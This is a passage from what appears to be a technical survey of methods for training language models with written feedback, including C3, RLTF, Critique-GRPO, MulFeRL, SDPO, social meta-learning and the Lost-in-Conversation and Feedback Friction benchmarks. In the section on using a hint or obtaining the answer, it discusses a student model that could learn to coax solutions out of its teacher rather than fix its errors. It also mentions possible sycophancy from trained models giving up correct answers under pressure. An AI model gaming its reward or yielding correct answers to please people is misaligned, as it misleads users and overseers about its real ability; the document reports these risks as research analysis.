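Here *κ* is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the flagged action, and *q* is the severity, 1 for a malformed call or an exact repeat and 0.5 for a near repeat. A near repeat with *Â* = 0.8 and *κ* = 0.9 gets a new advantage of −0.36. The correction is stronger when the model was more confident in the bad action. Unflagged tokens keep their advantages, as do flagged tokens whose advantage was already negative.

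Jian and colleagues also turned the same flags into ordinary penalties, subtracted from the reward at the turn where the behaviour occurred. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on seven question-answering sets was 47.8% for PPO, 47.1% with the penalties and 50.2% with C3. PPO calculates advantages from the total reward, so a penalty can also lower the credit of sensible searches made before the repeated one, whereas C3 changes only the flagged passage.

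The penalties even failed to discourage repetition. In tests on 51,713 questions, the model repeated queries in 0.16% of cases after plain PPO, 0.47% with the penalties and 0.06% with C3. These rates are so low that avoiding repeated searches can't directly explain C3's gain of 2.4 points. Most of that gain came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the seven sets, where PPO had lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 56.4% and C3 raised it to 67.9%. The average gain on the other six sets was about 1 point.

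On WebShop, the penalties helped at first but later did serious harm. Qwen3-4B reached a success rate of 69.0% with them, slightly above plain PPO's best result of 67.4%, then fell to 11.2%. By then, its final reasoning had grown so long that 86% of responses hit the length limit, often before the agent could buy anything. With C3, PPO peaked at 70.8% and ended the same period at 60.8%.

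## RLTF: written critiques that improve the first attempt

Someone who asks a model for a solution or a short story usually wants a good answer without having to criticise a draft first. Critiques are easier to get during training, when developers can have annotators or a second model comment on every attempt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can learn from these critiques to give better first answers even when there is no critic. They call this setting reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF).

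Let *x*₀ be the problem and *y*₀ the first answer. The critic's comment is *c*₀, and the model writes a revision *y*₁ from *x*₁, which contains all three. Ordinary multi-turn RL maximises the reward *R* over the whole exchange, while RLTF is after the reward of the first answer alone:

multi-turn objective: E[ *R*(*x*₀, *y*₀) + *R*(*x*₀, *y*₁) ]

single-turn objective: E[ *R*(*x*₀, *y*₀) ]

A model can score well on the first objective by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't help a user who has no critic. Some other methods provide a teacher at test time, but in RLTF the model has to answer without one.

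### Training on the revision as a first answer

The first of the two RLTF methods, *self-distillation*, trains the model to give the revision in response to the original problem, which the version in RISE does not do.

In one puzzle, the model has to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. It wrongly answers that there is no path. The critic points out that the model could have moved down from the second cell, and the model corrects its answer to "right, down, down, down". Training then makes the corrected answer more likely when the model sees only the puzzle. The revision prompt requires a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt, so the text can read like a first answer.

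For each problem, the model writes eight first answers and revises them after critiques. Each revision gets an advantage *A*, its reward minus some baseline, and the update follows

*A* · ∇ log *π*(*y*₁ | *x*₀)

Revisions with a positive advantage thus become more likely as first answers. Ordinary RL on both turns continues alongside.

### Choosing the baseline

GRPO's usual baseline would be the average reward of the eight revisions. When all of them are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. If a revision succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *N* gives no update with probability

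*p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of eight revisions has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸, or about 66%. At a 99% success rate, it is 92%. The model therefore learns less from critiques as they become more effective, even if its first answers are still mostly wrong.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first answers from each revision's reward. Suppose two of the eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are right. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, where the usual baseline would give 0. A wrong revision would get −0.25. The advantages of right revisions shrink to zero only as the first answers become right.

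They also considered comparing each revision's reward with that of its own first answer. The model would then learn nothing from exchanges in which both answers are correct, although the second solution may be worth learning. The comparison would also usually be noisier, because a single reward varies more than an average of eight. In tests on logic puzzles and mathematics, the first-answer average worked better than the revision average. Simply imitating correct revisions did worse than either, since the model learns nothing from the incorrect ones.

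### Dropping the importance weights

The model wrote the revision with a critique in view, but the update changes its behaviour without one. The textbook correction for this mismatch is to multiply each update by an *importance weight*:

*w* = *π*(*y*₁ | *x*₀) / *π*(*y*₁ | *x*₁)

A revision that is a thousand times less likely without the critique would count for a thousandth as much. With these weights, the average update equals the gradient of the single-turn objective, so the update is unbiased.

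The weight of a long answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences per token compound. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 0.13 per token, a difference of about 14%. Over a whole answer it averaged 142, or a factor of about 10⁶². Weights that vary this much make the updates extremely noisy. Song and colleagues tried two ways of clipping the weights, but training was still unstable. Setting every weight to 1 gave better results, and they accept the resulting bias as the lesser problem.

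The bias may be more useful than this suggests, because it brings the critic's information into the first answer. With exact weights, the average update is the same as in ordinary single-turn RL, so the critiques could only change the amount of noise. Without the weights, a solution counts in full even if the model would almost never find it alone.

### Learning to predict the critique

The second method, *feedback modelling*, leaves the revision where it is and also trains the model to write the critic's comment. It maximises

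multi-turn objective − *λ* · E[ −log *π*(*c*₀ | *x*₀, *y*₀) ], with *λ* = 0.2

where the model sees the problem, the attempt and a request for a critique. The extra term is ordinary SFT on the critic's words.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques improves a model's answers most when success is rare. If only a fraction *ε* of attempts succeed and failures earn a reward of 0, nearly all attempts contribute nothing to a basic reward-driven update. The signal-to-noise ratio is then at most √*ε*, and estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/*ε* attempts, or about 1,000 at a success rate of 0.1%. A critique, by contrast, gives the model up to 200 words to learn from after every failure.

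The second part of the argument is that the rare successes may change the model's internal representations in only a few directions, while critiques also provide information about others. The proof covers a simplified model early in training, when its attempts still resemble those of the starting model, and it assumes that the critiques are informative about the directions the successes miss. It shows that the representations change but doesn't establish that this improves the answers.

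A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers when no critic is available, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds on logic puzzles and the 500 MATH problems in MATH500. Self-critique improved accuracy more with prediction training, although accuracy levelled off after a few rounds. In mathematics, rewarding the model for self-critiques that led to correct revisions was not enough without the prediction term.

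### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the critic was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. In Knights and Knaves, each of five islanders either always lies or always tells the truth, and the learner has to work out which from their statements. In Binary Matrix, it has to give the distance from every cell of a small grid to the nearest 0.

Each cell gives the percentage of first answers that were right and, after the arrow, the percentage right after a revision with the critic's help. The names in brackets are the training sets for MATH500.

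| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 → 11.9 | 37.3 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 → 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 → 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 98.9 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 → 58.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
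| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 → 58.3 | 55.8 | 57.8 → 74.1 | 59.8 → 76.5 | 63.6 → 79.3 |

On Knights and Knaves, two-turn GRPO taught the model to use critiques, and 63.6% of its revised answers were correct, but its first answers were slightly less accurate than after single-turn training. Both RLTF methods more than doubled first-answer accuracy. The pattern was the same on Shortest Path, where the model trained with single-turn GRPO got stuck answering every puzzle by saying that no path existed.

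On Binary Matrix, by contrast, plain two-turn RL raised first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single-turn RL, so practice at revising can improve the first attempt without any special objective. One possible reason is that the untrained model almost never solved these puzzles, and the second turn gave it more chances to find a first success. It could then have used the working procedure on either turn. This doesn't explain why the same training failed to carry over on the other two puzzles.

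The gains in mathematics are much smaller. On MATH500, self-distillation beat single-turn GRPO by 2.2 or 4.0 points, depending on the training set, and feedback modelling beat it by 4.1 or 7.8. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between the puzzle and mathematics results to how closely the training problems resemble the test problems. The same program generated the training and test puzzles, while the training and test problems in mathematics came from different collections.

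The second figures in each cell support this. After feedback modelling, a critique added only 3.0 points on Knights and Knaves, so the model had little left to gain from the critic. On MATH500 with DAPO training, a critique still added 20.4 points, almost the same as before training, so the critic remained useful even though the model had become better at mathematics and somewhat better at using critiques.

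For creative writing, the model trained on story prompts from LitBench, and other models graded its work out of 10. Self-distillation scored 8.80 on LitBench, compared with 6.83 for single-turn GRPO, but Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, reached 8.25. The story-trained model also improved on WritingBench, whose tasks include legal and financial writing, scoring 6.71 compared with 5.71 before training and 6.29 for two-turn GRPO. This is some evidence that the gains transfer, but only from one kind of writing to another.

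### A critic much larger than the learner

The critic has 235 billion parameters and the learner has 8 billion. Like GPT-4 in MINT, the critic had no answer key but could still reveal its own solution. In the grid puzzle above, the critique listed every cell on the path to the destination. In a mathematics problem where the learner added two numbers incorrectly, the critique gave the correct total, 56,841. Training on the revisions may therefore partly teach the learner the critic's solutions, reworded by the learner.

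RLTF and two-turn GRPO used the same critic, so the critic's strength alone can't explain why RLTF did better. It could explain much of RLTF's lead over single-turn GRPO, which had no access to the larger model. Song and colleagues did not compare RLTF with training Llama directly on Qwen's own solutions, which would have been useful.

In one RLTF test, a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct replaced each critique. Self-distillation worked much less well with this sentence than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Two-turn GRPO gave about the same first answers on Knights and Knaves with either kind of feedback, since the model learned little from the critiques under that method anyway. The text of the critiques therefore matters, but this test doesn't show whether it helps by diagnosing the error or by giving away the solution.

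### Critique-GRPO: help when every attempt fails

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a model on critique-guided revisions as answers to the original question. The method uses revisions only when every first answer is wrong, which leaves GRPO no right answer to compare with the wrong ones. The model revises its wrong answers after critiques, and the method adds a few of the revisions, preferably correct ones, to the original group of answers.

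Adding one correct revision to eight failed first answers raises the average reward to 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. Critique-GRPO also replaces the usual importance weights for revisions with a function that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so that unfamiliar but correct steps have a larger effect.

Critiques can help a model solve questions on which ordinary RL has stalled. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. Given only the feedback that its answer was wrong, the model solved about 7% of these questions on revision. Adding the correct final answer to the feedback made no difference, but a step-by-step critique raised the share to 55%.

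The gains from training on these revisions were smaller. The table gives average first-answer accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Best GRPO version without critiques | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, told the final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
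| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

For Qwen2.5, more than four fifths of the 4.4-point lead over GRPO comes from a difference of 11 problems across two small tests, AMC23 (40 problems) and AIME24 (30 problems). In an ablation, how the revisions were used mattered more than adding them. Adding one random revision to the group raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added another 3.1.

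Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B write its own critiques. It averaged 68.1%, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o, so the method didn't need a stronger critic, at least in this case.

### MulFeRL: learning from the step out of failure

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, likewise ask for a critique only when all eight attempts fail. The critic reads the failures together and writes one comment, which names the main mistake and lists steps to fix it. The comment goes into a fixed slot at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model writes eight new attempts. It can go through this loop twice. What happens next depends on the new attempts:

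- If some are right and some wrong, GRPO compares them as usual.
- If all are right, GRPO has nothing to compare, so a second loss contrasts them with the failures from the turn before.
- If all are still wrong after the last turn, the model learns nothing from the problem.

The all-right case is the same difficulty that RLTF solves with its first-answer baseline. MulFeRL pairs each right answer *y*⁺ with a random earlier failure *y*⁻ and minimises

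−log *σ*( *τ* · [ *s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻) − *γ* ] )

Here *s* measures how much more likely an answer is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model, averaged over the answer's tokens. The constants *τ* and *γ* set the steepness of the loss and its target margin. The formula resembles DPO's, but an answer checker determines which answer is preferred.

Unlike RLTF and Critique-GRPO, MulFeRL scores the new answers with the critique still in context. It never directly trains the model to give those answers without a critique, so any improvement in first answers has to carry over from training with critiques. This apparently happens, since with GPT-4o as the critic, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 46.3% on first answers over the same eight tests, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. On MATH500, removing the contrast loss lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 76.1%. Removing the whole loop lowered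 it to 70.8%, but this also removed the extra attempts along with the critiques.

### SDPO: judging the original attempt again

The methods so far all need the model to write a revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the feedback without one. In their method, SDPO, the model reads its original attempt again with the feedback *f* in context and calculates how likely each token now looks. The advantage of a token is

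*A* = log *π*(token | *x*, *f*, text so far) − log *π*(token | *x*, text so far)

In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and Qwen3-8B writes a range that ends at *n* + 1, which in Python includes *n*. The feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the end of the range it wrote, but to little else. If the probability of a token there fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its advantage would be log(0.3/0.9) ≈ −1.1, while advantages in the rest of the program would stay near zero. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage.

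On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SFT on successful revisions that the starting model wrote after seeing the feedback reached 42.7%. Training and testing used the same 131 problems, so the result shows faster learning on these problems rather than transfer to new ones. A random half of each problem's tests provided the feedback, and the full set determined the score. On three unrelated benchmarks, the average fell from 43.5% to 42.4%.

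The feedback consists of the test results and, where one exists, a correct program from the same group of attempts. In a shorter run, test results alone led to 39.9%, a correct program alone to 42.6%, and both together to 48.3%. Much of the benefit therefore came from comparing a failure with a solution the model had already found. SDPO also requires a model good enough to judge its own work, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO.

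SDPO made visible self-correction rarer. In separate runs on science questions and tool use, its responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and usually more accurate. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times and repeated a calculation four times before choosing the wrong option. The SDPO model's answer was correct and about a seventh as long.

### The same methods with weaker critics

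Li and colleagues compared the four approaches on one training set, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the learner and feedback modelling as the version of RLTF. The comparison also tests how much each approach depends on a strong critic. GRPO without critiques averaged 61.2% first-answer accuracy over the eight tests, compared with 50.3% for the untrained model.

| Critic | SDPO | RLTF | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
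|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| The learner's own starting version | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 68.4 |

RLTF beat GRPO by 1.6 points with GPT-4o as the critic, but scored 1.5 points below GRPO when the critic was no stronger than the learner. This strengthens the suspicion that the 235B critic caused much of the improvement on the puzzles. Critique-GRPO with self-critique only matched GRPO here, although Zhang and colleagues had found a clear gain with the larger Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering.

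Only MulFeRL gained clearly from self-critique, beating GRPO by 4.4 points. With the weakest critic it only matched GRPO, even though it could still make its extra attempts, so those attempts probably add little without a useful critique. Li and colleagues designed MulFeRL and also ran the competing methods, and they may have tuned their own more carefully. They also tested SDPO outside the setting its designers emphasised, giving it written comments on mathematics instead of test results.

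All the training problems were mathematical, but MulFeRL also improved first answers on science and general knowledge. After MulFeRL training with GPT-4o's critiques, Qwen3-4B scored 50.2% on GPQA's science questions, compared with 43.9% after GRPO. Better reasoning transferred to these subjects, but this doesn't show that the model became better at correcting itself. Li and colleagues came closer to testing correction by giving the trained models GPT-4o's critiques at test time on TheoremQA. Every method improved with more rounds of feedback, and MulFeRL stayed ahead throughout, but its first answers were already the best.

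## Social meta-learning: a teacher in one domain, a test in another

RLTF uses critiques during training so that a model can manage without them later. *Social meta-learning* instead teaches a model to make good use of comments while someone is there to help. The term originally described how children learn to learn from other people. At Google DeepMind, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a training method in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. They tested the trained models on subjects and styles of feedback not included in training, which few other studies of correction have done.

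### Two loops of learning

The *student* is the model in training. It works on a problem in dialogue with a *teacher*, a second model whose weights stay fixed. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from private information *k*. In mathematics *k* is the correct answer or solution, and in programming it is the result of running the student's code on tests. The state grows as in RISE, but the feedback now depends on *k*, which the student never sees:

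*s′* = [*s*, *a*, *f*], with *f* drawn from teacher( · | *s*, *a*, *k*)

The *inner loop* is a single conversation. The student's weights don't change during it, so whatever the student learns from the teacher exists only in the text of the conversation and is gone when the next problem starts.

The *outer loop* uses GRPO to train the student's weights across many conversations. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if the student reaches a correct answer within the turn limit and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for understanding a hint or asking a good question. The algorithm is therefore ordinary multi-turn RL, and "meta-learning" describes what Cook and colleagues hope the student learns.

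The teacher also makes hard problems more useful for training, because GRPO needs at least one success in a group to learn from it. Suppose a student solves a problem in 1% of single attempts but in 20% of conversations. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, in a group of eight single attempts, and 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, in a group of eight conversations.

### Results on mathematics

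Cook and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 500 others. They also ran the main comparisons on Qwen3-8B. Training conversations had at most four turns, while test conversations had up to ten and used a format similar to MINT's. They used GRPO with groups of eight conversations, no KL penalty and a discount of 0.7 per turn, so a success on the fourth attempt was worth 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 when measured from the first.

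A model trained on conversations with a teacher writes up to four responses per rollout, so Cook and colleagues trained one single-turn control with groups of 32 attempts instead of eight. The two models did about equally well on their first answers. Over longer conversations, the model trained with a teacher steadily increased its lead over the control, and it kept improving for up to ten turns. SFT on the student's side of successful conversations worked less well than RL, and ten-turn conversations were no better for SFT than four-turn ones.

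Four turns may be enough because most of the benefit comes early. When Cupiał and colleagues gave untrained models ten attempts with critiques, the second attempt brought 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain, depending on the task set. The first five attempts brought 70.8% to 86.8%.

The control with 32 attempts matches the amount of text generated, but includes no hints or practice at retrying. The test also stops at the first right answer, so a model scores higher over ten turns if it merely stops repeating itself. Cook and colleagues did not test their trained student with a bare request to try again, or with hints from a different problem, as Gehring and colleagues did for RLEF.

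They do offer one piece of evidence that students use what the teacher writes. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each teacher message. For a student trained on successful ten-turn conversations, this probability rose as the conversation went on, while for the untrained model it showed no clear trend. Varied guessing would produce little of this rise, but copying a leaked answer would also produce it.

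The untrained Gemma solved more problems at test time when a stronger model taught it. The teacher's strength mattered much less in training. When Gemma-3-12B was the teacher in the test, students that had trained with stronger teachers had little advantage over those that had trained with Gemma itself. Weak critics had held back most of the methods in Li and colleagues' comparison of RLTF with its alternatives, but those critics had to find the error without knowing the answer.

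### Transfer to other subjects

Cook and colleagues tested transfer between mathematics and programming in both directions. They gave programming problems from LiveCodeBench to the student trained on mathematics. The teacher had no solutions to these problems and saw only the public tests and their results, which it put into words. The student's first programs were about as good as the untrained model's, but it solved notably more problems over several turns. The student with single-turn training did not improve in this way. In the other direction, they trained on 2,000 programming problems from OpenCodeInstruct and tested on Omni-MATH, and the student again became better at using feedback. Both tests go further than RLEF's because the subject and the source of the feedback change together.

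Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied the same method to a larger reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained it only on mathematics and then tested it with a teacher on three other kinds of problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Untrained | Single-turn RL | RL on conversations |
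|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42 | 42.35 | 56 |

Single-turn RL on mathematics barely changed these scores, while RL on conversations improved all three. The average gain over the untrained model was 6.9 points, but two thirds of it came from Linguini.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the models on ten tasks without a teacher, including games, mazes and film recommendations. The model trained on conversations did better than both the untrained model and single-turn RL on seven of them. Its scores average 53.5, compared with 48.8 before training. (The paper gives 51.65 and 46.92, which don't match its own ten scores, but the difference is almost the same.) Three tasks account for more than four fifths of the gain: the word-grouping puzzle Only Connect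 Wall (53 to 72), maze navigation (75 to 87.5) and circuit decoding (17.92 to 26.42). Single-turn RL scored higher on circuit decoding, at 31.85.

The task closest to repairing an error from environment feedback is Aider Polyglot, the set of code-editing exercises that Ekbote and colleagues used for Murphy. The score on it fell from 21.33 to 18.67, although single-turn RL lowered it further, to 12.15. Practice with a teacher's explanations may therefore help less when the only feedback is an unexplained test failure.

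### Using a hint or obtaining the answer

The student earns the same reward whether it works out its mistake or gets the teacher to reveal the solution. Cook and colleagues consider the incentive to draw information out of the teacher an advantage, and it would be one in a conversation with a human expert. But the student could get better at obtaining answers without getting better at correcting errors.

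Klissarov and colleagues instructed the teacher not to reveal the solution and checked its messages for leaks. Together, a text search and a judging model with access to the solution flagged 0.3% of cases. Even if each of nine messages in a conversation carried that risk, fewer than 3% of conversations would contain a leak, far too few to explain a 14-point gain on Linguini.

That check covered Gemini and GPT models as released, but a student trained with this reward might learn to draw more of the answer out of its teacher. Cupiał and colleagues note that smaller teachers more easily give away an answer they have been shown. Cook and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B as a teacher and report no check for leaks.

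A hint can also supply much of the solution without stating the answer. In one of Klissarov and colleagues' examples, the student has to approximate the solution of a differential equation, and that solution changes sharply near both ends of an interval. On its second attempt, the student uses a wrong equation for the left end. The teacher writes that the term −2*y* should not be there. The student first thinks its equation is correct, then rescales the variable, finds that the term vanishes and accepts the correction. It then does the same at the right end, which the hint did not mention, and reaches the correct solution.

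That last step suggests a test that could tell the two explanations apart, though neither study includes it. After the student solves each problem, researchers could give it a similar one without the teacher. The student could avoid repeating its mistake if it had understood it, but not if it had only obtained an answer.

Another approach is to vary what the teacher knows, which Cupiał and colleagues did with untrained models. In mathematics, giving the teacher the answer made little difference, and giving it the full solution helped no more than the answer alone, so leaks are unlikely to account for most of what a teacher contributes there. The teacher's knowledge mattered most on Linguini, the test with the largest transfer, where giving the teacher the answer more than doubled the share of problems solved.

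Klissarov and colleagues also tested the student without a teacher. They trained it to predict the teacher's comments, much like feedback modelling in RLTF, and then had it criticise its own answers without any private information. It did better than a student working with a teacher that knew the answer. Leaked answers can't explain that result, although it concerns self-critique rather than the use of someone else's advice.

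This training may also make a model too ready to change its answers. Each training conversation ends as soon as the student answers correctly, so every objection follows a wrong answer and the student never practises defending a right one. In Klissarov and colleagues' examples, the untrained Gemini repeated a wrong answer word for word after detailed corrections, while the trained model tried something new. They call this greater plasticity and ask whether it could encourage sycophancy, but they did not test this. The risk is real, since the SCoRe models that Abbasloo and Cheng challenged gave up right answers under almost any argument.

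### Lost-in-Conversation: a problem in pieces

The Lost-in-Conversation benchmark avoids leaks because the simulated user knows only the question. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits ordinary test problems into small pieces, or *shards*. The user gives the overall request first and then reveals at most one more shard per turn.

In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably assume that no snowballs melt and say 3 hours. It then has to drop that assumption. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, which leaves a net gain of 12 an hour, so the right answer is 60/12 = 5 hours.

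Laban and Hayashi compared this *sharded* version with the *full* problem and with a *concatenated* version, which lists all the shards in one message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, sharded scores were on average 39% lower than full scores. Concatenated scores were only about 5% lower, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

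Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each problem ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). In sharded conversations the good runs scored 16% lower than with the full problem, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

Models seem to do worse partly because they keep relying on their own earlier answers. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 over four tasks when given the full problem and 59.1 when given the sharded one. When the user ended the conversation by restating every shard, the score rose only to 76.6, although GPT-4o now had the complete problem in a single message. On mathematics and code, models also did worse when they answered early, averaging 30.9 when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison is not controlled, since the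 problems on which models answer late may differ from the others.

Cook and colleagues used the benchmark to test whether practice with corrections also helps when the feedback only supplies more of the question. In their training, every problem was stated in full in the first message. The table gives Gemma-3-12B's scores on the mathematics part after training on Omni-MATH.

| Training | Full problem | Sharded problem |
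|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Single-turn SFT | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| Single-turn RL | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Multi-turn SFT | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Multi-turn RL | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Multi-turn RL raised the sharded score by 7.2 points and single-turn RL by 1.0. With 95% margins of error of one or two points, that difference is unlikely to be chance. This is good evidence of transfer between styles of feedback, but the transfer is limited. Multi-turn RL narrowed the gap between the sharded and full-problem scores by only about a sixth, from 29.3 points to 24.2. On the programming part, single-turn RL barely changed the sharded score (from 51.5 to 51.6), and multi-turn training on mathematics again did better.

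Training directly on sharded problems closes more of the gap. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model first on complete problems and then on conversations with more and more shards. They argue that rewarding only accuracy encourages a model to guess at every turn, so in a tenth of the training conversations they withheld part of the problem and rewarded the model for abstaining.

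The trained Qwen3-8B rose from 72.8 to 82.2 on sharded mathematics, only 5.0 points below its concatenated score. The training and test problems both came from GSM8K, so this is largely improvement on a familiar task. But its sharded scores also rose from 46.1 to 63.2 on database queries and from 48.5 to 52.3 on calls to software tools, although it had trained only on mathematics and code. Waiting for missing information therefore also seems to transfer to some extent.

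The share of training conversations that reward abstention has to stay small. Qwen3-1.7B's sharded scores averaged 58.8% of its concatenated ones before training, 64.3% after training without abstention, and 71.9% when a tenth of the conversations rewarded abstention. When half of them did, the figure dropped to 27.4% because the model declined to answer too often. A later method, *MAIGO* (2026), instead uses self-distillation with cleaned conversation histories.

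### Q-priming: teaching the student to ask

Social meta-learning on its own led the student to ask questions only slowly. Cook and colleagues therefore added *Q-priming*, a round of SFT before RL. They generated conversations and replaced some of the student's wrong responses with questions to the teacher. At turn *t*, the probability of replacing a wrong response was

*P*(*t*) = 0.75^*t*

This gives 75% at the first turn, 56% at the second and 42% at the third, so the student learns to ask mainly at the start.

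The student model wrote each question from its failed attempt and the teacher's private information. This makes the questions useful, but a student without the answer might not generate some of them.

The habit lasted through the RL that followed. On Omni-MATH, the student with Q-priming also solved more problems over several turns than one whose SFT data had no added questions. On Lost-in-Conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified each response as an answer attempt, a clarifying question or one of several other types. After Q-priming and RL, Gemma made far fewer premature attempts and was over five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as before training.

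In Cook and colleagues' version of the benchmark, the user reveals the next shard whether or not the model asks for it. Asking a question therefore brings no extra information and helps mainly by keeping a premature answer out of the conversation. Cook and colleagues report how Q-priming changed behaviour on this benchmark but not how it changed the score, so the value of asking is clearer on Omni-MATH, where a teacher can reply.

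## Feedback Friction: correct advice that models do not use

Cook and colleagues, and Klissarov and colleagues, trained models to make better use of a teacher's comments. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how much good advice models fail to use without such training. They gave models a critic that knew the right answer and measured how far the models still fell short. MINT's feedback gain can't measure this, because a small gain may only mean that the critic was weak.

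### Ten rounds with a well-informed critic

A solver model attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, compares the attempt with the correct answer (and a worked solution, where the dataset has one) and explains the error. The solver then tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view, for up to ten rounds. In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then loses 2 more. The solver correctly gets 35 after the first loss but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. GPT-4.1 mini points out that it should have subtracted from 35, and the solver corrects its answer to 33.

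The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks:

- mathematics: the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, and MATH-500
- factual questions: TriviaQA and PopQA
- multiple choice: MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA
- five-digit multiplication, once in ordinary numbers and once in base 16

Jiang and colleagues told the critic not to reveal the answer, and software replaced any answer that still appeared in the feedback with "[masked]". It hid the letter of the correct option, every accepted name for a factual answer, and the final number in mathematics. For ordinary multiplication it also hid the partial products, because seeing them would have reduced the problem to addition.

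Feedback Friction compares each score with a ceiling, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of all the feedback. The paper gives no formula for the ceiling, but the ceiling drops below 100% where the feedback was faulty.

### Accuracy below the ceiling

Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the ceiling. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short, or roughly five to seven problems. On GPQA, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points. Both Claude models came close to 100% on ordinary multiplication, but no model passed 20% in base 16. The base-16 result looks more like a lack of skill than resistance to advice. The feedback showed the correct partial products and hid only the final sum, so the solver mostly had to add them up.

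Detailed comments did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

The GPQA result is strange, though, because trying the four options in turn would solve every question by the fourth attempt. Maverick had its earlier answers in the prompt and still left about 14% of the questions unsolved after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often repeated the same one or two options.

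### Unused advice or poor advice

To find out why problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, sort the two Claude versions' failed exchanges by cause. The table gives percentages of the failures. The rest had other causes, such as ambiguous questions or answers in the wrong format.

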